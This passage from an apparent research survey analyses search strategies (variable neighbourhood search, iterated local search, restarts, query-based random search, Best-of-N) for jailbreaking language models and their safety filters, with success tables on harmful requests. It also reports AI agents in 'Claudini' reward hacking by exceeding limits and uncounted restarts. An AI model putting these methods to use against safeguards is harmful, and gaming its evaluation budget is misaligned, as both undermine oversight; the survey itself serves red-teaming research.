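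The result also depends on how the descent chooses among improving changes. Once two of the three words have changed, swapping the last one lowers the margin by 3.0, while restoring either changed word lowers it by 0.5. A method that takes the best change always picks the swap. A method that tests changes in random order and takes the first improvement will, two-thirds of the time, restore one of the changed words before it finds the swap. Brimberg and colleagues note that taking the first improvement is faster and often leads to better optima from random starting points, but that the reverse may be true from good ones.

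VNS does better if it can make shakes larger than four words. The average costs for the 30-word text are roughly as follows.

| Search | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Four-word shakes with descent | 3,800 |
| Variable neighbourhood descent, up to three words | 2,500 |
| Every set of three words, in random order | 2,030 |
| Basic VNS, shakes growing from 1 word up to 30 if needed | 1,700 |
| Reduced VNS, shakes of 1 to 5 words | 1,350 |

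Basic VNS benefits because a ten-word shake has a 25 per cent chance of including two of the right words. Swapping all 30 words and then restoring them one at a time is certain to find the failure, in about 750 queries. But this works only because each of the other 27 words adds the same penalty, which descent can remove without affecting anything else. In a real text, a ten-word change could create new interactions and lead descent to a quite different text.

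Reduced VNS uses even fewer queries because it skips descent, which uses most of its queries to undo unnecessary swaps. A shake can find this failure by chance because a text with up to two unnecessary swaps still has a margin of zero or less. If even one unnecessary swap prevented the failure, a shake would have to swap exactly the three words and no others, and descent would be more useful.

### Many possible replacements

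With 50 synonyms per word instead of one, the outcome depends on how many of them work. If all 50 affect the classifier in the same way, a shake is just as likely to succeed as before, but each round of descent requires testing 1,500 changes instead of 30. Four-word shakes would then take about 190,000 queries on average. The tester could avoid most of these queries by trying only a few synonyms per word.

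If only one synonym works for each of the three words, a shake must choose two of the right words and the right synonym for both. A four-word shake then succeeds about once in 60,000 attempts, and the search needs around 450 million queries on average. There are 508 million possible sets of three swaps, so blind shaking again saves little compared with trying them all. More generally, if a share $q$ of the replacements works at each word, the chance that a shake finds a useful pair is multiplied by about $q^2$.

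*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search (2023)* describes a similar difficulty with program code, where a variable can have a great many possible names. The paper tested two existing search methods for text, including a particle swarm, with the same candidate names as its own method. It concluded that combinatorial search is inefficient when the set of names is large.

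When a language model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random shake has almost no chance of picking two specific tokens. VNS could still work if many different tokens have a similar effect, or if the shake draws from a shorter list. GCG's gradient shortlist is one such list, but it ranks tokens by the predicted effect of changing one position alone. In the three-word example, each useful swap looks harmful by itself, so the shortlist would not favour it. A list of fluent or related words might be more useful because it wouldn't depend on the gradient at the current input.

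### Neighbourhoods beyond single swaps

VNS needs a series of neighbourhoods, which can be formed for text in other ways besides changing more words. The neighbourhood sizes below are for an input of 20 distinct tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000.

| Permitted change | Number of neighbours |
|---|---|
| Delete one token | 20 |
| Exchange the places of two tokens | 190 |
| Move a block of tokens elsewhere in the input | 1,330 |
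| Replace one token | 2.56 million |
| Insert one token | 2.7 million |
| Replace two tokens | 3 trillion |
| Replace three tokens | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ |

The neighbourhoods produced by deleting and reordering tokens are small enough to check completely in about 1,500 runs of the model, roughly as many as three steps of GCG with its original settings. Hansen and Mladenović say that practitioners often order neighbourhoods by how much work they take to search, which would put deletions and moves before replacements. A search could therefore check the small neighbourhoods completely whenever replacing tokens stops helping. The method can also move the whole group of free tokens. If the fixed question has 15 tokens, there are 16 places to put the group.

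When a search can change the input's length, testers need a rule for comparing losses across lengths. A longer input can always do at least as well as a shorter one if some choice of the extra tokens has no effect, so a lower loss after an insertion may only show that the search had more tokens to adjust. Testers can set a maximum length for every method or add a small penalty per token.

Paraphrases form a less definite neighbourhood because nobody can list them all. *Joint Prompt Optimization of Stacked LLMs using Variational Inference (2023)* has a language model propose several local rewrites of the current prompt, scores them and keeps the best. *Beyond Magic Words* comes closer to VNS by changing the radius of its paraphrase neighbourhood on a schedule. To find reliable prompts, it looks for the worst rewording within the radius and then revises the prompt to handle it. Either search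 may fail to find a better paraphrase only because the suggestions were poor, so failure doesn't show that the text is a local optimum.

### Related methods in published attacks

Two searches of the web and two of a preprint archive found no published test of VNS, under that name, against a language model. The closest result was *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which searches for sequences of changes to colour, brightness, contrast and rotation that make an image classifier fail. The method changes one item in the sequence at a time until that stops helping, then lengthens the sequence and continues. This resembles variable neighbourhood descent, although the method also includes an evolutionary algorithm.

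On one image collection, the success rate rose from 35.5 per cent with an earlier method to 49.1 per cent, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the neighbourhood search. Sun and colleagues give a narrower comparison on another collection, where lengthening one sequence from three changes to five, by applying rotation and saturation twice each, raised the success rate from 23.8 to 35.5 per cent. A thesis by van Dijk (2021), *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, also tests local search that can escape local optima, but on small image classifiers.

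Several text and feature searches contain parts of VNS. Lei and colleagues' search changes several words together, but it uses gradients to choose them and has no growing random shake. The winning malware search in Verwer and colleagues' competition flips more features after an improvement and fewer after a failure, which is the opposite of VNS. That rule makes sense for descending quickly, whereas VNS enlarges its changes once descent stalls.

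Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) directly compared positions for the free tokens in *Beyond Suffixes*. They ran GCG on 100 harmful requests with the free tokens either before or after the request, then also tried the finished tokens in the other position. A separate language model judged the answers. The table gives the success rates on five open models.

| Model | Searched after the request | Also tried before it | Searched before the request | Also tried after it |
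|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45% | 46% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 41% | 35% | 36% |
| Vicuna 7B | 91% | 97% | 83% | 99% |

Neither position is better for every model. With 100 requests, only the difference on Mistral is clearly too large to be chance, and the one on Qwen is borderline. Moving the finished tokens added between 0 and 16 percentage points, but it also gave each request two attempts instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt. A fairer comparison would use the second attempt to try another set of tokens in the original position.

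The effect was much larger when Eddoubi and colleagues moved tokens between models. Tokens found on the other four models and placed after the request succeeded on Vicuna in 15 to 25 per cent of cases. Trying them before the request as well raised the success rate to between 52 and 73 per cent. Tokens that GCG optimised on those models for placement before the request also worked on Vicuna about half the time, whichever model they came from. Almost any unusual string before the request might therefore have a similar effect on Vicuna. A test with random tokens could separate the effect of an unusual string from the effect of the search.

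The evidence on input length is weaker. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that lengthens its input when progress stalls. The paper reports success on every request for 40 open models, but the method also changes the target answer and the optimisation schedule during the search, so the overall success rate doesn't isolate the effect of the extra length.

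### The test that is missing

A useful test would compare VNS with other ways of using the same amount of computation after a descent stalls. All the searches should use the same descent method, starting inputs, loss and prompt template. The template matters because even simple random search can perform well with a carefully designed prompt, as Rando and Vaiter (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*. TextAttack, an open toolkit for testing text classifiers, already separates the search method from the permitted changes, and Yoo and colleagues used such a separation to compare searches fairly.

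Four ways of continuing after a stall would separate the parts of VNS.

| Method | Next starting input |
|---|---|
| Random restart | A new random input |
| Fixed shake, as in iterated local search | The best input, with the same number of tokens changed each time |
| Shuffled shakes | The best input, with shake sizes in random order |
| VNS | The best input, with shakes that grow after failure and return to one token after success |

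The shuffled method should use each shake size as often as VNS did. If it does equally well, the benefit comes from having several shake sizes and not from their order. If random restarts do equally well, staying near the best input has no advantage at that budget. The tester should choose the fixed shake size and $k_{\max}$ on separate requests, because choosing them on the test set would favour the method with more settings to adjust.

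GCG needs an extra rule for deciding when a search has stalled, because it samples swaps and can accept a worse input. The tester could treat a search as stalled when the best loss has not fallen for a set number of steps. A comparison run should let GCG continue without shakes, since it may leave some local optima by itself. The budget has to include the computation used by every shake and every later descent.

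Berger and colleagues found that even a search guided by approximate gradients gave only minimal improvements on the easily broken classifiers in common benchmarks. A test of VNS therefore needs models and requests on which ordinary descent sometimes succeeds but often fails, and it should report results at several budgets.

Brimberg and colleagues suggest recording the distance between successive local optima and the size of each shake that leads to improvement. For text, the tester should measure distance both by changed positions and by insertions and deletions. If most improvements follow small shakes even when the search tries large ones equally often, that would support the assumption that good inputs lie close together.

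Some test cases should also contain a known failure. For instance, a researcher could train a small model to answer in German only when three particular words appear together in an English question. As in the three-word example, one or two of the words would have no effect. A search that finds nothing has then definitely missed a failure, and adding irrelevant words would show how quickly each method's success rate falls.

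## Shakes and restarts: how to spend a fixed search budget

VNS enlarges its shake each time it fails to find a better input. A tester can also keep the shake at one size, or drop the current input and start again from a new one. On a fixed budget, every step used to improve an old input leaves one fewer for a new one.

### The four parts of iterated local search

Iterated local search (ILS) shakes the current local optimum, descends again, and keeps either the old optimum or the new one. Lourenço, Martin and Stützle split the method into four parts in *Iterated Local Search*, and a developer can change each part separately. The examples in the table are for a 20-token input.

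| Part | What it does | A simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Supplies the first input | 20 random tokens |
| Descent | Leads from any input to a local optimum | Single-token swaps |
| Shake | Changes the local optimum at random | Replace three tokens |
| Acceptance rule | Picks the local optimum to shake next | Keep the one with the lower loss |

ILS in effect searches only among local optima, which it can do because they usually have much lower losses than random inputs. Basic VNS is a version of ILS whose acceptance rule always keeps the input with the lower loss and whose shake size changes according to a rule.

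The starting point matters mainly when the budget is small. Lourenço and colleagues ran iterated local search on a scheduling problem, both from random starts and from the output of a good construction method. The constructed starts could give better results early on, but in longer runs the random starts sometimes did better.

### The size of the shake

If the shake is too small, descent undoes it, as happens with every one-word shake in the earlier three-word example. No acceptance rule can help there, because the search never reaches a second local optimum. If the shake replaces every token, ILS becomes a series of random restarts, and each descent uses nothing from the earlier ones.

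The best size between these extremes varies a lot. Lourenço and colleagues tested ILS on the quadratic assignment problem, which places facilities at sites so that pairs with heavy traffic are close together. The table shows mean objective values (lower is better) for three instances with 30 or 60 facilities. The last column is equivalent to random restart.

| Instance | Acceptance rule | 3 moved | A quarter | Half | Three-quarters | All |
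|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kra30a | Keep the better | 2.51 | 1.06 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| kra30a | Always take the new | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| tai60a | Keep the better | 2.31 | 1.71 | 2.94 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| tai60a | Always take the new | 1.36 | 2.63 | 3.02 | 3.14 | 3.18 |
| tai60b | Keep the better | 2.44 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| tai60b | Always take the new | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

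When the search kept only the better solution, three-item shakes did much worse than random restart on two of these instances. When it always moved to the new local optimum, the same shakes were the best choice on tai60a and one of the best on kra30a. A tester therefore has to consider the acceptance rule when tuning the shake size. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that a search that needs variety should accept many small shakes instead of one large one.

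Small shakes also save time, because the descent that follows needs fewer steps. On a travelling salesman problem with 5,915 cities, ILS completed 8,820 descents in two minutes, while random restart completed 34. With 100 cities, ILS completed only about three times as many as random restart. A 20-token input is a small problem by comparison, so the time saved on text may be modest. Still, a search that keeps 17 of its 20 tokens should need fewer steps than one that starts from a random input.

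The kind of change matters as well as its size. A good shake is hard for descent to reverse, so a search that descends by swapping single tokens might shake by moving a whole block. The search can also change the problem briefly. In the oldest ILS work that Lourenço and colleagues know of, the search altered the costs slightly, descended on the altered problem, then restored the original costs and descended again. A tester could do the same by briefly searching for a slightly different target answer. Functional homotopy, which Wang and colleagues used on language models, is a related method that alters the model's parameters instead.

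### Accepting worse inputs

Between "keep the better" and "always take the new" lies a rule borrowed from simulated annealing. The search always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a rise in loss of $\Delta$ with probability

$$e^{-\Delta / T},$$

where the temperature $T$ usually falls during the search. A rise of 0.5 has a 37 per cent chance of acceptance at $T = 0.5$ and a 0.7 per cent chance at $T = 0.1$.

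Simulated annealing applies this rule to every small change, without a full descent in between. It therefore has to leave a local optimum one step at a time, whereas ILS jumps out and applies the rule only to the local optimum it reaches next. In the three-word example with two synonyms per word, annealing at a constant temperature of 0.5 needs about 18 queries on average to find the failure. At a temperature of 0.1 it needs about 11,600, because it almost always rejects the first step and usually reverses any first step it accepts. ILS with two-word shakes needs about nine, including the six that confirm the original text is a local optimum. Annealing can work well here, but only at a suitable temperature, just as ILS depends on a suitable shake.

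Published GCG already accepts worse inputs at times, so a shake may add less to it than to strict descent.

On travelling salesman problems, where good routes tend to resemble each other, keeping the better of the old and new routes worked best. For 1,002 cities, Lourenço and colleagues found routes that exceeded the optimum length by 0.14 per cent with that rule, 1.55 per cent when the search always took the new route, and 2.72 per cent with random restart. The quadratic assignment results differ because very different solutions to that problem can be almost equally good. As with VNS, it is unclear which of the two problems text resembles.

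An ILS run that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum from which no shake of the chosen size leads to anything better. *Local Optima Networks and the Performance of Iterated Local Search* (Daolio, Ochoa and colleagues, 2012) studied this on 270 artificial problems with 18 yes/no features each, small enough to list every local optimum. The shake flipped two features, so each local optimum had only 153 possible shakes. On four of the problems, none of 500 runs found the best solution. One remedy, described by Lourenço and colleagues, is to restart the search after a set number of shakes without improvement.

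### The arithmetic of restarts

If each search succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $R$ searches succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^R .$$

If each search has a $p = 2$ per cent chance of success, the first success takes 50 searches on average, but 50 searches have a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing. The tester needs 149 searches for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. That number falls to 29 if $p$ is 10 per cent and rises to 598 if $p$ is 0.5 per cent.

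The formula applies to repeated searches on one request, and it can badly overstate the benefit of repetition when $p$ is an average over many requests. Suppose a single search succeeds 4 per cent of the time on half the requests and never on the rest, so that $p$ averages 2 per cent. After 149 searches per request, the tester has found a failure on nearly all of the first half and none of the second. The success rate is therefore about 50 per cent, not the 95 per cent the formula gives.

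Failed searches usually use more computation than successful ones, because they continue until their limit. Daolio and colleagues give the expected total cost as

$$\mathbb{E}(T) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,T_{\text{fail}} + T_{\text{success}} .$$

If failed searches average 500 steps and successful ones 200, then at $p = 2$ per cent the first success takes $49 \times 500 + 200 = 24{,}700$ steps on average.

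The search can take more evaluations than trying every input. In Daolio and colleagues' experiments, ILS with restarts needed an average of about 22,000 evaluations on the smoothest problems, which had around 43 local optima each. On the most irregular problems, which had nearly 14,000 local optima, it needed about 7.9 million, even though each problem has only 262,144 possible solutions. These searches had to find the single best solution, which is harder than finding any one of several failures, but the results still show how little descent helps when the loss is almost random.

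### One long run or many short ones

Let $F(t)$ be the chance that a search succeeds within $t$ steps. Splitting a budget into $R$ short runs of $t$ steps is better than one long run when

$$1 - (1 - F(t))^R > F(Rt).$$

The table shows three invented cases with a budget of 500 steps.

| How successes arise | One run of 50 steps | One run of 500 steps | Ten runs of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a long build-up | 0.1% | 60% | 1% |
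| With the same chance at every step | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Quickly from a few starts, never from the rest | 10% | 10% | 65% |

One long run works better than several short ones if the search has to find many tokens that work together before the loss falls far enough. GCG changes one token per step, so a run with far fewer steps than free tokens leaves most of its random start unchanged. Short runs are better when most starts lead to dead ends. This may have been true of the malware search by Verwer and colleagues, though its restarts also had better starting points.

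Average success rates usually can't show which case applies. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, doubling GCG's iterations from 500 to 1,000 raised its success rate from 44.5 to 59.0 per cent. If every request had the same 44.5 per cent chance, at least one of two separate 500-iteration searches would succeed on 69 per cent of requests, so restarting would be better than one long search. If the search succeeded on the same requests every time, a second short search would add nothing, and the long search would be better. Only repeated searches on the same requests can tell the two cases apart.

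A tester can use such pilot searches to choose a cut-off. If the search restarts every $t$ steps, the expected number of steps to a success is at most $t / F(t)$, where $F(t)$ is the probability that a run succeeds within $t$ steps. Suppose 1 per cent of pilot runs succeed within 50 steps, 6 per cent within 100, 15 per cent within 200 and 25 per cent within 500. The bounds are then 5,000, 1,667, 1,333 and 2,000 steps, so restarting after 200 steps looks best.

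Restarts lose much of their value on very large problems. According to Lourenço and colleagues, descents from different random starts on these problems reach almost the same objective value, as a percentage of the optimum. This is expected if the objective is a sum of many loosely connected parts, since random variations in the parts average out. With 100 times as many independent parts, the relative spread is a tenth as large. Much better solutions still exist, but random restarts hardly ever find them. Inputs of 20 tokens may be too short, and their tokens too closely connected, for this effect to matter much.

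### Betting on the best early run

A compromise is to start several runs and continue only the most promising one. *An Improved Generic Bet-and-Run Strategy for Speeding Up Stochastic Local Search* (2018) traces this "bet-and-run" strategy to Fischetti and Monaci, who had the best results with five initial runs. *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Traveling Salesperson* (2016) reports the best overall results on the travelling salesman problem and a network-covering problem when 40 runs each used 1 per cent of the time and the best of them received the remaining 60 per cent. *Bet and Run for Test Case Generation* (2020) adapts the strategy to searches for software tests, where the initial runs differ only in their random seed.

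The strategy depends on early losses predicting final ones. If runs that start slowly often finish best, the tester may stop the runs that would have done best. Continuing several runs reduces this risk but leaves fewer steps for each.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, use a version called BOSS with GCG to find one suffix that makes a model comply with many harmful requests. BOSS starts ten runs of 30 steps from the same initial suffix, continues four of the results for 50 steps each, and chooses among all 14 finished suffixes. The total is 500 steps, the same as the single long run in the comparison. They searched on Llama 2 with 20 requests and measured success on HarmBench's standard set of 200. The success rate on Llama 2 rose from 43.7 per cent with the single run to 78.7 per cent with BOSS.

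### Breadth or a better selection rule?

BOSS divides the steps among several runs and also replaces the average loss with a new rule for comparing suffixes. The rule first sets aside suffixes that reach a low loss on too few requests. It then ranks the rest by a combination of the average loss over all requests and the average over the hardest half.

Suppose suffix A has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.6 on four requests, and suffix B has a loss of 0.9 on each. A has the lower average, 0.8 compared with 0.9. But if a loss below 1 counts as low, B has a low loss on all four requests and A on only three. B also has the lower average on the hardest half of the requests, 0.9 compared with 1.4. The new rule would rank B higher, which seems sensible if the tester wants as many failures as possible.

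Xiao and colleagues ran two partial versions that both keep the several short runs. One uses the new rule only to choose which runs to continue, and the other uses it only for the final choice. The last column of the table is a rough estimate for the missing version, which would use the average loss for both choices. The estimate assumes that the effects of the two uses of the rule add up. For GCG, this gives 55.0 + 65.2 − 78.7 = 41.5. I-GCG here is a different method from the one with that name in *Claudini*, and GJO is a GCG variant that places fewer constraints on the answer.

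| Method | One long run | New rule for continuing | New rule for final choice | Full BOSS | Breadth alone, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% | 41.5% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% | 42.0% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% | 56.9% |

On this estimate, breadth alone would help I-GCG by about 12 points and slightly harm the other two. Xiao and colleagues also tried the finished suffixes on seven other models. For those models, the same calculation puts breadth alone 1 to 2 points above the long run, while full BOSS was 12 to 17 points above it. The effects may not be additive, so these estimates are only a rough guide, but most of the improvement seems to come from the selection rule.

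Several initial runs are still useful because they provide more suffixes to choose from under the new rule. Xiao and colleagues varied the number of initial runs at a fixed total of 500 steps and found that several runs did better than one, often with the best results at around ten. However, they used the new rule throughout, and a single initial run leaves it few suffixes to choose from. A long run passes through hundreds of suffixes, and the last is not necessarily the best. Applying the new rule to suffixes stored during one 500-step run would show whether the tester needs separate runs.

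The reported time was 195 minutes for BOSS with GCG and 471 minutes for the long run, although both used 500 steps and the stated setting was 128 tests per step. Xiao and colleagues attribute the shorter time to the staged search, but dividing the same number of steps among more runs should not by itself more than halve the time.

BOSS again improved all three methods when the search used a different model, Yi 1.5. I-GCG gained 55 points, GCG gained 10.5 and GJO gained only 1. According to the table's caption, its standard deviations are placeholders, so we can't tell whether GJO's one-point gain is more than chance.

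### What AI agents tried when their searches stalled

The AI agents in *Claudini* made most of their progress by combining published methods and tuning the settings. Their few new ideas were mostly ways to escape local optima. The main agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, added these when tuning stopped helping. One version replaced some tokens at random whenever a search went a set number of steps without improving. Another returned to the best stored state before making the random change, since a stalled search may have drifted away from it. The agent also added iterated local search, a decades-old method that was not part of the published attacks it started from.

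The clearest success came in tests on an OpenAI safeguard model, which has public weights and labels messages as safe or unsafe. In each of two independent runs, the agent developed its methods on a single harmful query. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 others.

| Method | Success on the 40 held-out queries |
|---|---|
| Best published method | 48% |
| Best from the first run, without ILS | 75% |
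| Best from the second run, with ILS | 80% |

The method from the second run is a version of GCG that can combine several promising token swaps in one step. It also uses ILS, shaking the best input found so far at regular intervals and continuing from there. The shakes get smaller as the budget runs out.

If the first run's best method reached 75 per cent without ILS, then ILS can't be the main reason for the gain. The two methods' results differ by only two queries out of 40, and both methods can change several tokens in one step, which might explain part of their lead over ordinary GCG. But an appendix gives the first method's success rate as 40 per cent, and doesn't explain why the main results say 75. If 40 per cent is correct, the case for ILS is stronger, though the two methods differ in many other ways.

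The held-out rates are probably somewhat too high as well, because *Claudini* reports the version from each run that had the highest success rate on those same held-out queries. The best published method had a similar but smaller advantage, because it was selected as the best of 33.

*Claudini* does not test the second run's method without ILS, and the other comparisons are less favourable to shakes. In the first safeguard run, a version with ILS had a loss of 2.13, compared with 1.19 for an earlier method without it. But the agent had tried 26 variants of the earlier method's settings and no variants of the ILS version's. The random-target experiments have the same problem. All four methods in the table build on the relaxation method ADC.

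| Change to ADC | Variants tried with other settings | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merger of two earlier versions, no stagnation shake | 46 | 0.116 |
| Random changes after stagnation | 21 | 0.369 |
| Return to the best stored state, then random changes | 5 | 0.899 |
| Replace the worst parallel search with a copy of the best | 0 | 1.573 |

The losses rise whenever the amount of tuning falls, so the table can't show whether shakes helped or harmed. It also covers only five targets. ADC, the record method, works on several inputs in parallel, so it isn't a single long run either.

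The evidence on restarts is equally mixed. The agent's first version, a form of GCG with several restarts, had a loss of 5.24, and a version with one start had 4.15. The first version also had a stagnation rule and a changing schedule that the second lacked, so any of the three might have caused the difference. Later, two agents built on different language models independently found the same variant of ADC, and both cut the default number of parallel starts by at least half. This suggests that fewer, longer searches suited that budget, although both agents changed other settings too.

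### Restarts outside the budget

Late in the first safeguard run, the agent began to lower its score without improving the algorithm, which *Claudini* calls reward hacking. The agent lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit, tried one random seed after another and kept the best, and started each run from the suffix the previous run produced.

Choosing the best of many seeds amounts to random restarts, and starting from an earlier result continues the earlier search. Both are legitimate if the budget includes all the runs, but here each run was counted as if it were the first. The seed search lowered the loss on the development query to 0.60, and the chain of continued runs lowered it to 0.03. Neither gain carried over to the held-out queries, because a seed or suffix found this way is fitted to one query. Finding another for each new query would require the same uncounted computation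 again.

A different agent, based on GPT-5.5, exploited the choice of start in the random-target task by copying the target into the initial input, which was possible because the input is longer than the target. This gave a mean loss of 0.04 on held-out targets, compared with 0.26 for the Claude agent's record method. The shortcut broke no rule, but the researchers wanted better search algorithms, so they told the agent to stop using it and left the version that used it out of the main comparison. In the "Hacked" test, that version did worse than the best tuned published method.

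## Searching a deployed model through queries

Most of the language-model searches described so far ran on the tester's own hardware, with a limit on the number of steps or arithmetic operations. A commercial chatbot usually runs on the developer's servers. The tester sends text, pays for each query and sees only what the service returns, so the search has to make as much use as possible of each answer.

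### What changes when the model is a service

Queries to a deployed model return no gradients, so GCG can't run on it directly, but they may return some token probabilities. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports that OpenAI began to provide them in December 2023, but only for the 20 most likely tokens. If the token that a search is meant to make more likely is not among those 20, the search gets no score. Anthropic provided no token probabilities for Claude models.

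*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a service can deny access to a user who sends too many queries in a short period. A search may send thousands of nearly identical messages, which account monitoring could easily notice. If the developer then suspends the account, the search fails for a reason unrelated to the model's answers.

A service may also have a safety filter, a separate program that checks the user's text or the model's answer and returns a standard refusal if it flags either. The filter can hide progress, because two blocked answers look the same even if one was much closer to a failure. Results depend on whether the filter was on. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) switched off an optional filter in the Gemini interface because an attacker would do the same, so their Gemini results describe the model alone.

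The developer may update the model or the filter during a search, sometimes without announcing it, and losses from before and after the update are not comparable. Testers can reduce this risk by using model versions with a fixed date, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did, and by resending some inputs at intervals. Interface changes can also break search methods. Two earlier methods stopped working when OpenAI changed how a setting they relied on affects the reported probabilities.

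### A yes-or-no answer gives no direction

Suppose a tester looks for five words that make a chatbot answer an English question in German. Each position has ten candidate words, only one of which is right, and the chatbot switches to German only when all five are right. If the service returned the number of right words, descent could settle one position at a time and would need at most 46 queries. If the tester sees only the answers, 99,999 of the 100,000 inputs look equally bad, and the tester has to try them blindly, which takes about 50,000 queries on average.

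A plateau is a region where all neighbours have the same loss. Only 45 inputs in this example have the failure as a neighbour, and even there the loss doesn't guide the search to the right swap. Shakes don't help either, because they lead to another point on the same plateau.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a score recording only success or failure makes the search essentially random. They had a second language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 and comment on it. This feedback guides the search, but how well it does so depends on the quality of the ratings.

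Randomness in a model's answers can reveal differences between inputs on a plateau. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the predicted probabilities, so the same input can fail once and work the next time. If each right word raises the chance of a German answer, the tester can compare inputs by how often they fail. Ranking two inputs correctly 95 per cent of the time takes roughly 27 queries per input if their failure rates are 20 and 40 per cent, and about 800 per input if the rates are 1 and 2 per cent. Comparisons therefore take the most queries at the start of a search, when failures are rare.

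### Noisy comparisons

Token probabilities can also vary between identical queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent one query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, with settings that should remove randomness, and received different probabilities for the first token of the answer. They found that this variation made their search less effective, though it still often succeeded.

Suppose repeated measurements of an input's loss have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a swap raises the true loss by 0.3. If the search compares the original and changed inputs using one measurement of each, it picks the wrong one about a third of the time. Averaging 15 measurements of each reduces the error rate to about 5 per cent but takes 15 times as many queries.

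A search can also stall if it compares each new input with the lowest loss it has ever recorded. If it measures 100 equally good inputs, the lowest result will be about 1.25 below their true loss on average. Later inputs then have to beat a lucky measurement, so the search may reject better neighbours. Measuring the current best input again before each comparison avoids this but takes one extra query each time.

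### Random search on token probabilities

Andriushchenko and colleagues used a simple local search that adds 25 tokens to the request, then repeatedly changes a few adjacent ones at a random position and keeps the change if it makes a chosen first token of the answer more likely. A tester who wants a German answer might choose "Die". RAL, the gradient-free method in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, also needs scores from the model but tests several token swaps per step.

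Each run could take up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts, although one run was usually enough. For harder requests, the search started from tokens that had already worked on an easier one. All the searches used handwritten prompts designed to get past safety training, which contributed to their success. The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. A dash means the main results don't list the combination.

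| Model | Handwritten prompt alone | With random search | With random search from an earlier solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72% | – | 100% |

Random search clearly helped on GPT-4 Turbo, where it made the attack succeed on 34 more of the 50 requests. On GPT-4o it added 14 successes, but only with a new prompt written for that model. The standard prompt had a success rate of zero on GPT-4o, and random search barely improved it. The scores may have given the search too little direction from that starting point. A search can therefore fail because it starts from a poor prompt, even if the method and the budget are adequate.

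### Repeated random variation

Best-of-N needs only the model's answers. It makes random changes to a request, such as altering capital letters and scrambling characters, sends each version once, and stops at the first harmful answer. It doesn't compare failed attempts or build on them, so a plateau doesn't misdirect the search. In terms of iterated local search, it repeatedly perturbs the original input without any descent.

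Hughes and colleagues tested this method in 2024 on 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked the apparent successes by hand. It succeeded on 89 per cent of the requests with GPT-4o, 78 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unmodified request worked 0.6 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 100 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 50 per cent of the requests with GPT-4o and cost $9, apparently for the whole set.

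Some of these successes come from repetition alone, although with 500 attempts per request, changing the text made the method 3.5 to 22 times as successful as repeating the request unchanged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that unchanged requests to a locally run model eventually produced a harmful answer for 50 per cent of goals according to a strict automatic judge. In an informal manual check the figure was about 42 per cent, so one refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

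An input that makes a model fail once may not do so reliably. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, only about 20 per cent of the answers were harmful. A developer who tried such a prompt once would usually see no failure, so a useful report gives the number of attempts as well as the prompt.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives a way to calculate success rates for smaller budgets from stored attempts. If $k$ of $M$ stored attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one success is

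$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N} .$$

If 5 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, a random 100 of them have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one success. The calculation is exact for the stored attempts, but it applies to a new search only if its attempts differ from one another. If the input and the model's answer are always the same, 1,000 attempts provide no more information than one. As expected, Hughes and colleagues saw very little improvement when they repeated unchanged requests with the randomness setting at zero.

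Forecasts for larger budgets are less certain. Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate $S$ after $N$ attempts with the formula

$$-\log S = aN^{-b} .$$

Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate on text at 10,000 attempts to within 4.4 percentage points on average. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts would reach 90 per cent at about 220,000. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a clean curve. It attributes the curve's shape to differences in difficulty between requests, and suggests that an apparent change after many attempts comes from the limited number of requests in the data. If a test set included a few more very hard requests, the estimate of 220,000 could therefore be much too low.

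### Evolution on a graded score

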